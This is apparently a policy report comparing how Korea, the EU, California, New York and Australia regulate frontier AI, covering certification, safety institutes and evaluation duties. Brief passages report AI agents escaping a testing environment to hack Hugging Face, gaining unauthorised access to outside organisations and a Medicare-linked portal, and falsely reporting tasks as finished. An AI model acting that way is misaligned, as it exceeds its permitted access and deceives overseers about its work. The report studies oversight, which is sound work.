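Training compute is a convenient trigger because developers can estimate it before training starts and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. It also spares small companies the work of determining whether a law on extreme risks applies to them. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be more closely tied to those risks, but applying it would require evaluating the model first, and there is no agreed way to do that.

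Park argues that the threshold needs review because the computing power a model uses while working on a task now matters as much to its capabilities as the power used to train it. The UK's cyber test results support this.

IAPP objects that the threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, is too high, and sees it as one of several ways the ministry narrowed the law's scope. The three conditions make this worse because a model must meet all of them, so the second and third can only exclude models. Article 32 doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it can complete a simulated cyberattack from beginning to end. It would make more sense for the law to cover any model that either reaches 10^26 operations or does worryingly well in evaluations.

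### Vague duties and paperwork

Park wants the safety guideline to be clearer, because companies can't predict what broad duties will require of them. The ministry could reply that precise instructions would soon be out of date, as happened with Part 68. Korea has reduced this problem by leaving the details to documents that the ministry can revise. But those documents still have to supply the details, and Park notes that the ministry's guidelines don't bind the courts.

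A more serious objection is that Article 32, like ISO/IEC 42001, relies on paperwork rather than performance. An official who reads that a model "showed limited cyber capabilities" can't tell whether the model was weak or the testers gave up early.

One reasonable reply is that a mandatory performance test would be premature without agreed limits for dangerous capabilities, and that a bad official test might reassure people more than no test would. Another is that reports are useful even without a pass mark. Like the FCC with its laboratory reports, the Korean ministry could compare how several developers tested for the same danger and ask the least thorough one to justify its approach. But with so few models above the threshold, the ministry won't have many reports to compare, and it would need staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

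Park proposes that the law should clearly define who must protect whom, and that international industry standards should replace many of its detailed duties. That could work fairly well for hiring software or medical devices, but for frontier models somebody would first have to write the test standards.

### Where the amendments stand

The presidential council on AI strategy, which advises the government, wrote in its AI Action Plan, finished in February 2026, that the Act's regulatory provisions lacked clarity and enforceability. The council had wanted changes before the Act took effect and had considered a delay, but settled for amendments afterwards. A separate bill to postpone the Act by three years had failed to win support in committee.

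Under the plan, as Park summarises it, the ministry is to change the protected group from "users" to "affected persons" and divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and the businesses that use AI. It is also to clarify how far a developer is responsible for what others do with its system, and improve the transparency rules. The plan also calls for changes to the lower-level rules, including stating clearly that general-purpose models don't count as high-impact AI. None of the proposed changes to the Act concerns the 10^26 threshold or the content of the frontier duties. The ministry has set up a task force to prepare the amendments.

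The amendments that have passed deal with other matters. One that took effect in July 2026 covers public bodies' purchases of AI and support for vulnerable groups, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Another, in October, requires publicly funded projects to share their training data, according to 이's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (2026).

Members of the Assembly have proposed many more amendments. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. The most important for frontier models came from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Depending on the details, the bill could cover a dangerous model that used less than 10^26 operations, and it could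 lead to a process closer to telecom approval. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. In early August, all nine bills were still at an early stage.

The strategy council has since made new duties less likely. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, it decided in November 2026 that the government should generally amend existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. It made an exception for misuse of AI that endangers people's lives or rights in ways current law can't address. The council also wants separate legislation for defence and national security, which the Act doesn't cover. It has given a task force on superintelligence until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

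Most Korean companies are worried about more ordinary duties. By late September, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries about the Act, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content (조, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, 2026). *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026) reports that in December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period, which is due to end in January 2027, arguing that the detailed criteria still weren't settled. Unless the government treated frontier developers separately, an extension meant to help Korean companies with labelling would also give the largest American developers another year without fines.

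## What do Korea's testing bodies examine in practice?

Korea's law doesn't require AI certification, but some companies and public bodies already have a certificate from the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which also writes the country's telecom standards. A separate government body, the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models.

TTA's certificate seems to depend heavily on how an organisation builds and manages its AI. The institute's work is much closer to frontier safety evaluation, but it has published few results.

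### An organisation with two jobs

TTA adopts standards at assemblies held twice a year. *TTA 인공지능 기반기술 프로젝트그룹 표준화 동향 및 전략*, by 이 and 김, who work at TTA, reports that eight technical committees and 56 project groups were preparing standards in October 2025. It lists 35 AI standards. Nineteen came from a group on basic AI technology, and the rest cover particular uses of AI. One of the 35 is about collecting pictures of diseased flatfish to train AI models.

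Few of these standards are tests. Of the 19 from the main AI group, seven define how to structure data, six set requirements, and the other six include protocols and reference designs as well as tests. 이 and 김 consider the collection fragmented and propose developing future standards in a fixed order, starting with requirements, then technical designs, then certification tests. TTA's standards for smart-city data systems already follow this order, ending with a conformance test. 3GPP similarly writes a radio requirement and then a test case for it.

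TTA can write a fairly telecom-like test when it is clear what to measure. On 4 December 2026 it adopted a standard for detecting watermarks, the hidden signals that developers add to AI-generated speech. The standard sets common conditions for checking whether a detector still finds the watermark in noisy or poor-quality recordings, ZDNet Korea reported. This should help phone companies compare tools for catching voice phishing, though a detector can't find a watermark if the criminal's software never added one.

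TTA tests much more than telephones. It has checked commercial drones for the Defence Ministry and helped the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety regulate digital medical products, according to DigitalToday (2026). In August 2026, the European certifier Nemko designated TTA as a test laboratory, which should help Korean exporters prepare for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (박, 2026, *TTA, EU CE인증 공인시험소 지정…국내서 CRA 대응 지원*). The same month, TTA began certifying AI for factories, from data preparation to the finished system (홍, 2026, *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행*).

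In its 2026 reorganisation, TTA replaced three divisions, for communications, AI and software, with four institutes. DigitalToday describes their work:

- The AI Communications Convergence Institute tests combinations of AI and networks, including 6G and AI that runs on the user's device.
- The AI Foundational Technology Institute certifies the reliability of AI models and services, and tests AI chips and data centres.
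- The AX and Software Institute helps industries and regions adopt AI.
- The Information Protection and Safety Institute works on hacking, leaks of personal data and safety incidents.

TTA kept its standards work in a separate headquarters, but the same chairman leads the whole organisation. ISO writes standards and leaves certification to others. Doing both has advantages, because people who run tests quickly find out when a requirement is impossible to check. The danger is that TTA may prefer requirements that suit its own laboratories or create demand for its certificates. A separate headquarters makes this less likely but doesn't remove the incentive.

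TTA also wants to please its customers. DigitalToday reports that TTA scored 87.2 in an outside satisfaction survey, up 3.5 points from the year before, and plans to simplify its application forms for tests. Simpler forms are welcome, but a hospital that relies on a certificate also has an interest in the result, and it might prefer a more difficult examination.

### What the AI trust certificate covers

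TTA's main AI certificate is the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT). In *Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs*, Shin, Kwak and colleagues at TTA (2023) compared four AI certification programmes and found little agreement on what to test. Certifiers mostly settled the test items with the client, so two certified products might have passed quite different tests.

One of the four was the Korean Standards Association's AI+ certificate, which has two separate parts. The association audits the company's quality management, and a testing company measures the product, including the accuracy of its AI. Shin and colleagues wanted a common standard that would make the programmes comparable.

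In December 2023, TTA and the Ministry of Science and ICT produced a Korean standard that sets requirements for trustworthy AI systems. It covers the whole life of a system, from planning to monitoring after release. In *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* (2023), the law firm Shin & Kim traces the standard's content to the ministry's 2020 ethics standards and a series of guidebooks for developers.

An early CAT certificate went to Monster, a service that uses AI in job interviews. The assessment covered risk management, governance of the technology, and qualities such as security, fairness and explainability, according to Venture Square's *Muhayu 'Monster' acquires AI reliability check and certification 1.0*.

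TTA's general guidebook from 2023 gives a better idea of what those broad terms cover. A comparison by NIST (2024) lists the guidebook's 15 requirements and 67 items to check. Nineteen of the items concern training data, such as where it came from and whether the people who labelled it had instructions. NIST's comparison doesn't mention CAT, so an assessor may not use this exact list. But the guidebooks contributed to the 2023 standard, and their subjects overlap heavily with CAT's.

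The guidebook phrases its items as questions to the developer. Some only need a document, while others could lead to a real test:

| Question for the developer | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Have you formed an AI governance group? | Appointments and minutes |
| Did you manage versions when the data changed? | Version records |
| Have you chosen numerical measures of bias, and do you manage them? | Monitoring records, or a new measurement |
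| Do you have a defence against inputs designed to fool the model? | A description of the defence, or an attempt to beat it |

The choice of evidence matters a lot for the last question, because a developer can describe a sensible defence that fails as soon as someone attacks it. Published accounts of CAT don't show how often TTA's assessors run the model themselves and how often they accept documents.

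The guidebook has a more basic gap for frontier models. NIST recommends that an organisation determine and document how much risk it will tolerate, and it found no equivalent recommendation in the guidebook. Without such a limit, a developer can identify and reduce a danger without deciding whether the remaining danger is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 at least requires the organisation to write its own criteria for that decision.

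None of the 67 items specifically covers what a model could help a malicious user do. An assessor could raise the subject under the first item, on risk factors and their "ripple effect", but would get no guidance on which dangers to test for or how hard to try. The two items on attacks against the model cover only attempts to copy or fool it.

### KT's language model

KT, one of Korea's large telecom operators, announced in July 2026 that its language model Mideum K 2.5 Pro had received CAT 2.0 certification. The model has 32 billion parameters, and KT offers it only to businesses, for tasks such as customer service and office automation. *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’* (Yun, 2026) describes CAT as private self-regulation, although Venture Square had named the science ministry as CAT's joint host.

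This is almost certainly not a frontier model under Korean law. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of this size with 10^26 operations would take:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5.2 × 10^14 tokens

That is about 520 trillion tokens, roughly 30 times as many as a trillion-parameter model would need to reach the same total.

The article's headline calls the model the first in Korea to pass "continuous verification". This means that KT, which already had a certificate for an earlier model, Mideum K 2.0 Base, obtained another for its successor, much like certifying a new model of phone. It doesn't mean that TTA monitors the model all the time. It is reassuring that KT didn't reuse the old certificate, but one example doesn't establish whether TTA would require a new one if KT changed the model's instructions, added a search tool or trained it further without changing the name.

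Yun cites high test scores, including about 87% of tasks completed in a benchmark that tests whether AI can work with real software systems. The article treats this as a pass for accuracy and stability, but the score comes from an industry benchmark, not TTA's assessment. The article doesn't report what TTA tested, how the model performed in that assessment or what score it needed. It also doesn't give an expiry date for the certificate or list the documents KT submitted. A phone's test report, by contrast, gives the measured power and the limit.

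KT has also helped create a test that others could use to examine its model. In June 2026 it released XL-SafetyBench, a set of 5,500 items covering the languages and cultures of ten countries (서 (2026), in *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*). Seventeen experts from companies, public bodies and universities took part. A business choosing a chatbot could ask KT and its competitors for their scores and compare them, which it can't do with a certificate alone.

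In October 2026, the Korean Standards Association certified KT DS, an IT company in the KT group, to ISO/IEC 42001 (주, 2026, *표준협회, KT DS에 AI경영시스템 국제표준 ISO/IEC 42001 인증 수여*). This certificate covers how KT DS manages AI, whereas KT's CAT certificate names a particular model. A customer could easily confuse the two, especially since TTA also gives CAT certificates for management.

### Gyeonggi Province's committees

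In May 2026, TTA certified the AI governance system of Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul. This was the first CAT certificate in the governance category. TTA used ISO/IEC 38507:2022, an international standard on how organisations govern their use of AI, according to DigitalToday.

The province has made its governor ultimately responsible for AI. A committee deliberates and advises, an AI bureau coordinates the work, and individual departments deploy AI. TTA reviewed decision-making, data use, organisational culture and values, compliance, and risk management.

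If a department wants a chatbot to answer questions about welfare benefits, TTA's review should make it easier to find out who approved the purchase, whether the department may use residents' data, and who has to respond if the chatbot gives bad advice. But the review doesn't establish whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

So a CAT certificate can concern either a model or an organisation that uses AI, and the initials don't show which. European accreditors kept management-system marks off cans of tomatoes because they worried about the same confusion. TTA could reduce the confusion by putting the category and the subject of the assessment next to the mark wherever it appears.

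Gyeonggi's certificate also has a different audience from KT's. KT wants to convince businesses that its model is reliable, while the province answers to residents who may never choose to use its AI. Those residents would learn more from a published summary of the weaknesses TTA found than from the certificate. DigitalToday lists the five areas but reports no findings.

### Testing a model's security

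TTA has offered a separate security test for AI models since July 2025. It covers design, data collection, development, deployment and operation, and TTA issues reports with the results, according to MLex's *South Korean technology association begins AI model security-testing service* (2025).

In ISO/IEC's terms, this is testing and not necessarily certification. A test report is probably more useful to many developers than a certificate, which would mostly reassure their customers. The report can describe a weakness in detail and help developers fix it before an attacker finds it.

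The service is also the closest thing in TTA's AI work to a safeguard evaluation, since security testers have to think like attackers. But testers who follow a model from design to operation may work much of the time on data storage, access controls and software, and MLex's summary doesn't mention attempts to get dangerous help from the model. Readers would need to know which attacks TTA tried, and for how long, before treating its report as evidence of frontier safety.

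### The AI Safety Institute

Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 as part of ETRI. It is based in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It has at least 30 or so researchers, the number who attended a workshop there in January 2026.

The institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, roughly one every 12 days. That pace suggests many of the evaluations used standard benchmarks rather than months of attacks by experts, but outsiders can't easily tell. ZDNet Korea reported in June 2026 that the list the institute published in May mostly gives the models' names and what it tested, without the data.

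The same report lists one partial exception, in which the institute and TTA jointly tested Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. They presented the test as the country's first AI safety evaluation. Most of the other models had no public safety grade or detailed scores by June 2026.

Some people in the industry suspect that the institute was reluctant to reveal how far Korean models lag behind foreign ones. The science ministry runs a project to develop Korean foundation models, and the institute belongs to a research body under the same ministry. ZDNet Korea doesn't show that this connection affected any result, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the institute withheld the scores.

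The institute has started to publish more. In June 2026 it released detailed figures from a joint test with Singapore that examined whether AI agents leak sensitive data. Some agents did their jobs well but handled data unsafely, and some reported work as finished when they hadn't used the necessary tools. These findings are more informative than a list of test names, but the institute replaced the models' names with letters, so a company still can't use the results to decide which agent to buy.

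Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, promised to publish nearly everything from future evaluations unless the company objects. This is a large improvement on keeping results secret, but it lets the developer block unfavorable findings, much as NESAS does for equipment vendors. A better rule would let a company delay or remove details that could help attackers, but not hide the overall result.

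The institute does work on dangerous capabilities. At the January workshop, its researchers and 11 American visitors discussed how AI could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The visitors came from the State Department, two national laboratories and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute presented research on testing agents in isolated environments and on automatically generating prompts about these threats. It was also developing software for running benchmarks and red teaming at larger scale, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026).

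By October the institute was testing the latest Korean and foreign models for dangers in cybersecurity, national security and the autonomous behaviour of agents (정 (2026), in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*). The British institute does the same kind of frontier evaluation. But neither the workshop account nor the list of 42 models contains results for these dangers. Public evidence therefore shows that Korea has people and software for such tests, but not how well the tests work or what they have found.

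Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a prompt that gets useful weapon instructions out of a model would be reckless. The institute could still publish how many attempts its testers made, how much computing power they used, and whether the model crossed a threshold chosen in advance.

In 2026 the institute also gained links to three leading developers through the ministry's agreements with Google DeepMind in April and Anthropic in June, and its own agreement with OpenAI. ZDNet Korea describes plans to share evaluation methods, attack AI agents to find weaknesses, and test models in Korean. The agreements should bring the institute useful expertise, but the account doesn't mention any commitment by the developers to wait for the institute's results before releasing a model.

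Korea AISI publishes its views on AI safety much more freely than its test results. For its fifth quarterly forecast, released in September 2026, the institute analysed news coverage and found that "AI safety institute" had become the most central term. It warned that this ranking reflected its own interests and choice of news.

### How the ministry divided the guidelines

The ministry gave TTA the guidelines on transparency and on the duties of companies that provide high-impact AI, and gave the safety institute the guideline on frontier safety. This division made sense because TTA already had a guidebook and a certificate for ordinary AI systems, while the institute was learning how to test dangerous capabilities.

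The high-impact guideline draws on TTA's guidebook, so a company that follows the guidebook to get a CAT certificate will probably have much of the paperwork the law requires. That saves effort, but it also lets TTA influence the standard, the legal guidance and the certificate. If TTA overlooks a problem in one of them, it may easily overlook it in the others.

The division looks like this across the four tasks:

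| Task | Ordinary and high-impact AI | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the test | TTA writes standards and guidance | The institute writes guidance; developers choose their own tests |
| Running it | TTA or another certifier, if the provider asks | Developers, with some separate tests by the institute |
| Checking the tester | Unclear for CAT | No formal arrangement under the Act |
| Acting on the result | Providers and buyers, with the ministry able to enforce legal duties | Developers, with the ministry able to order corrections |

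TTA's strongest role is in the first two tasks for ordinary AI. Its role in checking testers is much less developed, and its own certificate needs such a check. Nemko's designation of TTA concerns European cybersecurity law, so it is little evidence of whether TTA's staff can judge a language model. The Korean forgeries of 2020 are a good reason to establish this more clearly before public bodies rely heavily on CAT.

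Certificates also do little for people who never chose the product, because they can't protect themselves by choosing a certified model. In a November interview with ZDNet Korea, Kim warned that even people who don't use AI can become its victims.

For frontier models, Korea hasn't formally given a certification body any of the four tasks. TTA could still contribute, as it did with Kanana, by running agreed tests or checking that records are complete. But the ministry turned to a research institute to work out what to test, which is normally already settled in telecom certification.

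## What do other frontier AI laws use instead of certificates?

Like Korea, California and New York ask frontier developers for reports instead of certificates. The two states make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Australia wants to add independent evaluation. The European Union's AI Act uses both approaches. It applies standards, self-assessment and CE marking to AI in sensitive areas, much as the EU does for phones, but puts the most capable general-purpose models under the direct supervision of a public office. Both parts were due to become enforceable in August 2026, but only the supervision started on time.

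### Two routes through one law

The AI Act's "high-risk" category resembles Korea's high-impact AI. The EU category covers systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act sets broad requirements for data, records, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and harmonised standards should supply the details. A company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply, as a phone manufacturer would be.

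For software that ranks job applicants, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer assesses the risks, tests the software and writes technical documentation.
2. It checks its own work against the Act's requirements, ideally with the help of harmonised standards.
3. It signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.
4. National authorities can investigate the system once it is on the market.

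Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require a notified body, and their developers can avoid one by fully applying harmonised standards. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarifies that adding AI to a product doesn't automatically require a notified body. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards if the product's own law allows it.

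Frontier models fall into a different category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add others because of their capabilities or reach. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The models need no CE mark or notified body. The Commission's AI Office supervises their developers.

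The separation exists mainly because the product-safety route starts from a system's intended use. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and built it around such uses. A general-purpose model can rank job applicants, write software and answer questions about viruses, so an assessor can't decide what to check from a single intended use. Many companies also build services on the same model. 김 explains that the EU wanted developers to manage risks early because a fault in the model could spread to all of those services.

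There was also very little to certify against. Months after the Act became law, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) still found no standards for the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations. The paper is a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

A single office also avoids depending on 27 countries to recruit people who understand frontier models. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, by March 2026 only eight had taken the basic step of telling the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, which was due in August 2025.

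European legislators seem to have only postponed telecom-style standards for frontier models. The EU AI Act lets frontier developers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard for their duties is published. Developers who follow that standard would then be presumed to comply.

Both routes can already apply to the same product. If a developer builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office may supervise both. If that system needs a third-party assessment before sale, the 2026 amendments assign the assessment to the Commission. This is a bit like the FCC taking back work from its private certifiers, and it makes the Commission both assessor and enforcer.

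### A code with limited legal effect

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It covers four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.

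A developer that signs the chapter writes a framework for handling these dangers, evaluates each model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report. The code asks for elicitation that matches what a realistic attacker could achieve. It also asks for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable because the field is so small, but it could tempt developers to search less thoroughly.

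This is much more specific than Korea's Article 32, but developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001.

Following the code also gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. The European Union states in its amending regulation that such codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption of conformity. A developer can point to the code to show how it complies, but the AI Office can still disagree. A developer that refuses to sign has to demonstrate compliance another way.

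### The standards that weren't ready

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline. Many national governments were also late to choose authorities and set up the system for assessing conformity. The EU's legislators concluded that companies faced a heavier burden than expected, because they would have had to meet broad legal requirements without the technical details.

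The Commission's first solution was to start the clock only when standards or other guidance became available. As the law firm CMS describes the plan in CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would have applied six months later for the listed uses and 12 months later for AI in regulated products, with a final deadline for each. The legislators dropped the link to standards and kept the deadlines as fixed dates:

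| High-risk AI | Original date | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists the same new dates. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied. In *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026), the Korean law firm Hwawoo warns companies that the EU has postponed the deadline but not the requirements.

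Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the rules will apply in December 2027 even if CEN and CENELEC haven't finished the harmonised standards. In that case, the developer of the hiring software will have to assess itself against the Act's general wording. A face-recognition developer would be worse off, because it would need a notified body.

Manufacturers may have few notified bodies to choose from. For 18 months from July 2026, the amendments let bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions. This should help manufacturers that want an early assessment, but the period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. To continue after that, the bodies will need a permanent designation under the AI Act.

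### The AI Office's first months

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million, compared with about $20,000 in Korea.

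Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Telecom regulators have similar powers over faulty phones, though the AI model never needed a certificate.

The office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

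On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies.

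Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by Euronews, says the companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

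Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the EU market. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, so outsiders can't easily tell how much this exclusion matters here.

Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post and urged the office to use its powers more actively. The criticism is fair, though the attack came before the office could enforce anything. We can't yet tell from the office's requests whether it can judge a good answer, only that it will reject an inadequate one.

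### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Korea's. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use and how they involve outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before releasing a new frontier model, developers publish a summary of their risk assessment. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

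California's SB 53 lets the developer choose the test and the threshold, and run the test itself. Nobody has to confirm that the testers were competent. If the result is bad, the developer has to do what its own framework promises. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the developer doesn't, or if it makes false statements about its risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

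New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar. Developers must publish their safety policies and a transparency report for their models, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Again, they choose and run the tests. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state had begun registering developers by mid-November 2026, 김 reports. Registration gives New York a list of the companies to oversee, whereas the AI Office had to identify them partly by sending questions.

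Congress may go further. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a single violation could reach California's maximum in four days.

### Australia's plan for independent evaluation

Australia's government had a more immediate reason to act. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's universal health care system, and the company didn't tell the government until September.

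In October a cross-party Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The nearest telecom precedent is Britain's Huawei centre, whose inspectors saw a great deal but couldn't make the company improve. The training condition would give Australia less power over developers that train their models elsewhere.

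On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a law for frontier developers operating in Australia and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

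With independent evaluation, someone other than the developer would run at least some of the tests. But the Australian government hasn't settled who would choose the test, how evaluators would prove their competence, or whether a bad result could delay a release. The government had set no date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

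The laws and plans divide the four tasks like this:

| | Who sets the test? | Who runs it? | Who checks the tester? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI | Standards bodies, once they finish | Usually the developer | National authorities | The developer must fix the system; authorities can withdraw it |
| EU, frontier models | The developer, guided by the code | The developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own tests | The AI Office | The developer must reduce the risk; the AI Office can order a withdrawal |
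| California | The developer | The developer | Nobody is required to | The developer must follow its own framework |
| New York | The developer | The developer | Nobody is required to | The developer must follow its own safety policy |
| Australia (planned) | Undecided | An independent evaluator | Undecided | Undecided |

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testers, but Britain has no frontier AI law. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, verify developers' safety claims or stop a release. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. By contrast, California can fine a developer that breaks its own promises, but it has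 no equivalent of the institute to judge whether those promises are adequate.

### Why supervision suits frontier models

The best evidence for disclosure and supervision is the timing of the EU's rules. The EU postponed its high-risk rules by at least a year because the standards and assessment bodies they depended on weren't ready. Enforcement of the frontier rules could begin on schedule because it depended on an office that could ask questions. The comparison isn't perfect, because legislators could have enforced the high-risk rules without standards if they had been willing to accept the cost to companies. But it suggests that a frontier law built around certificates would still be delayed because the tests hadn't been written.

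A certificate issued before sale would also have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, since the agent escaped while OpenAI was testing it. The Medicare breach may also have happened before release. OpenAI later told the Australian committee that it had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model went online improperly. Incident reports and security duties can cover training and testing if the law says so clearly. Australia's plan clearly covers them, while the EU is arguing about whether its law does.

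Trade law is a further obstacle to certificates. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade sets rules for how countries apply standards and conformity assessment to imported products, but it does not cover services. A phone is a product, whereas most frontier models stay in the developer's data centre and process requests from abroad, which looks more like a service. A country that wanted others to accept its laboratory's evaluation of such a model might be unable to rely on the agreement.

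The agreement also assumes that a product stays largely the same. If a manufacturer changes an approved product, the authorities should check only enough to be confident that it still complies. This works for a phone with a new antenna, because engineers know which measurements the antenna could affect. But when a developer trains a model further, it may be impossible to know which abilities have changed until someone tests them.

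The EU makes a similar assumption about high-risk AI. Under the amended Act, a company that lawfully sells one unit before the new rules apply can keep selling units of the same "type and model" afterward, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This is easy to apply to a scanner with AI inside, but harder to apply to an online system that exists as a single service and changes every few weeks.

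Certificates are still possible despite these problems. Software can already carry the EU's CE mark, and the AI Act lets the developer of a system that keeps learning specify some changes in advance, so that those changes don't trigger a new assessment. Governments could also negotiate an agreement designed for AI services, but they couldn't simply add frontier models to the recognition agreements that let a laboratory in one country test phones for another.

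### The trouble with letting developers choose

Suppose two developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks. One gives its model a simulated company network and a budget of 100 million tokens, while the other uses short puzzles and a budget of one million. Each reports that its model stayed below the developer's threshold. Both reports could be true, and both developers might have complied fully with California law, but a reader still wouldn't know which model is more dangerous.

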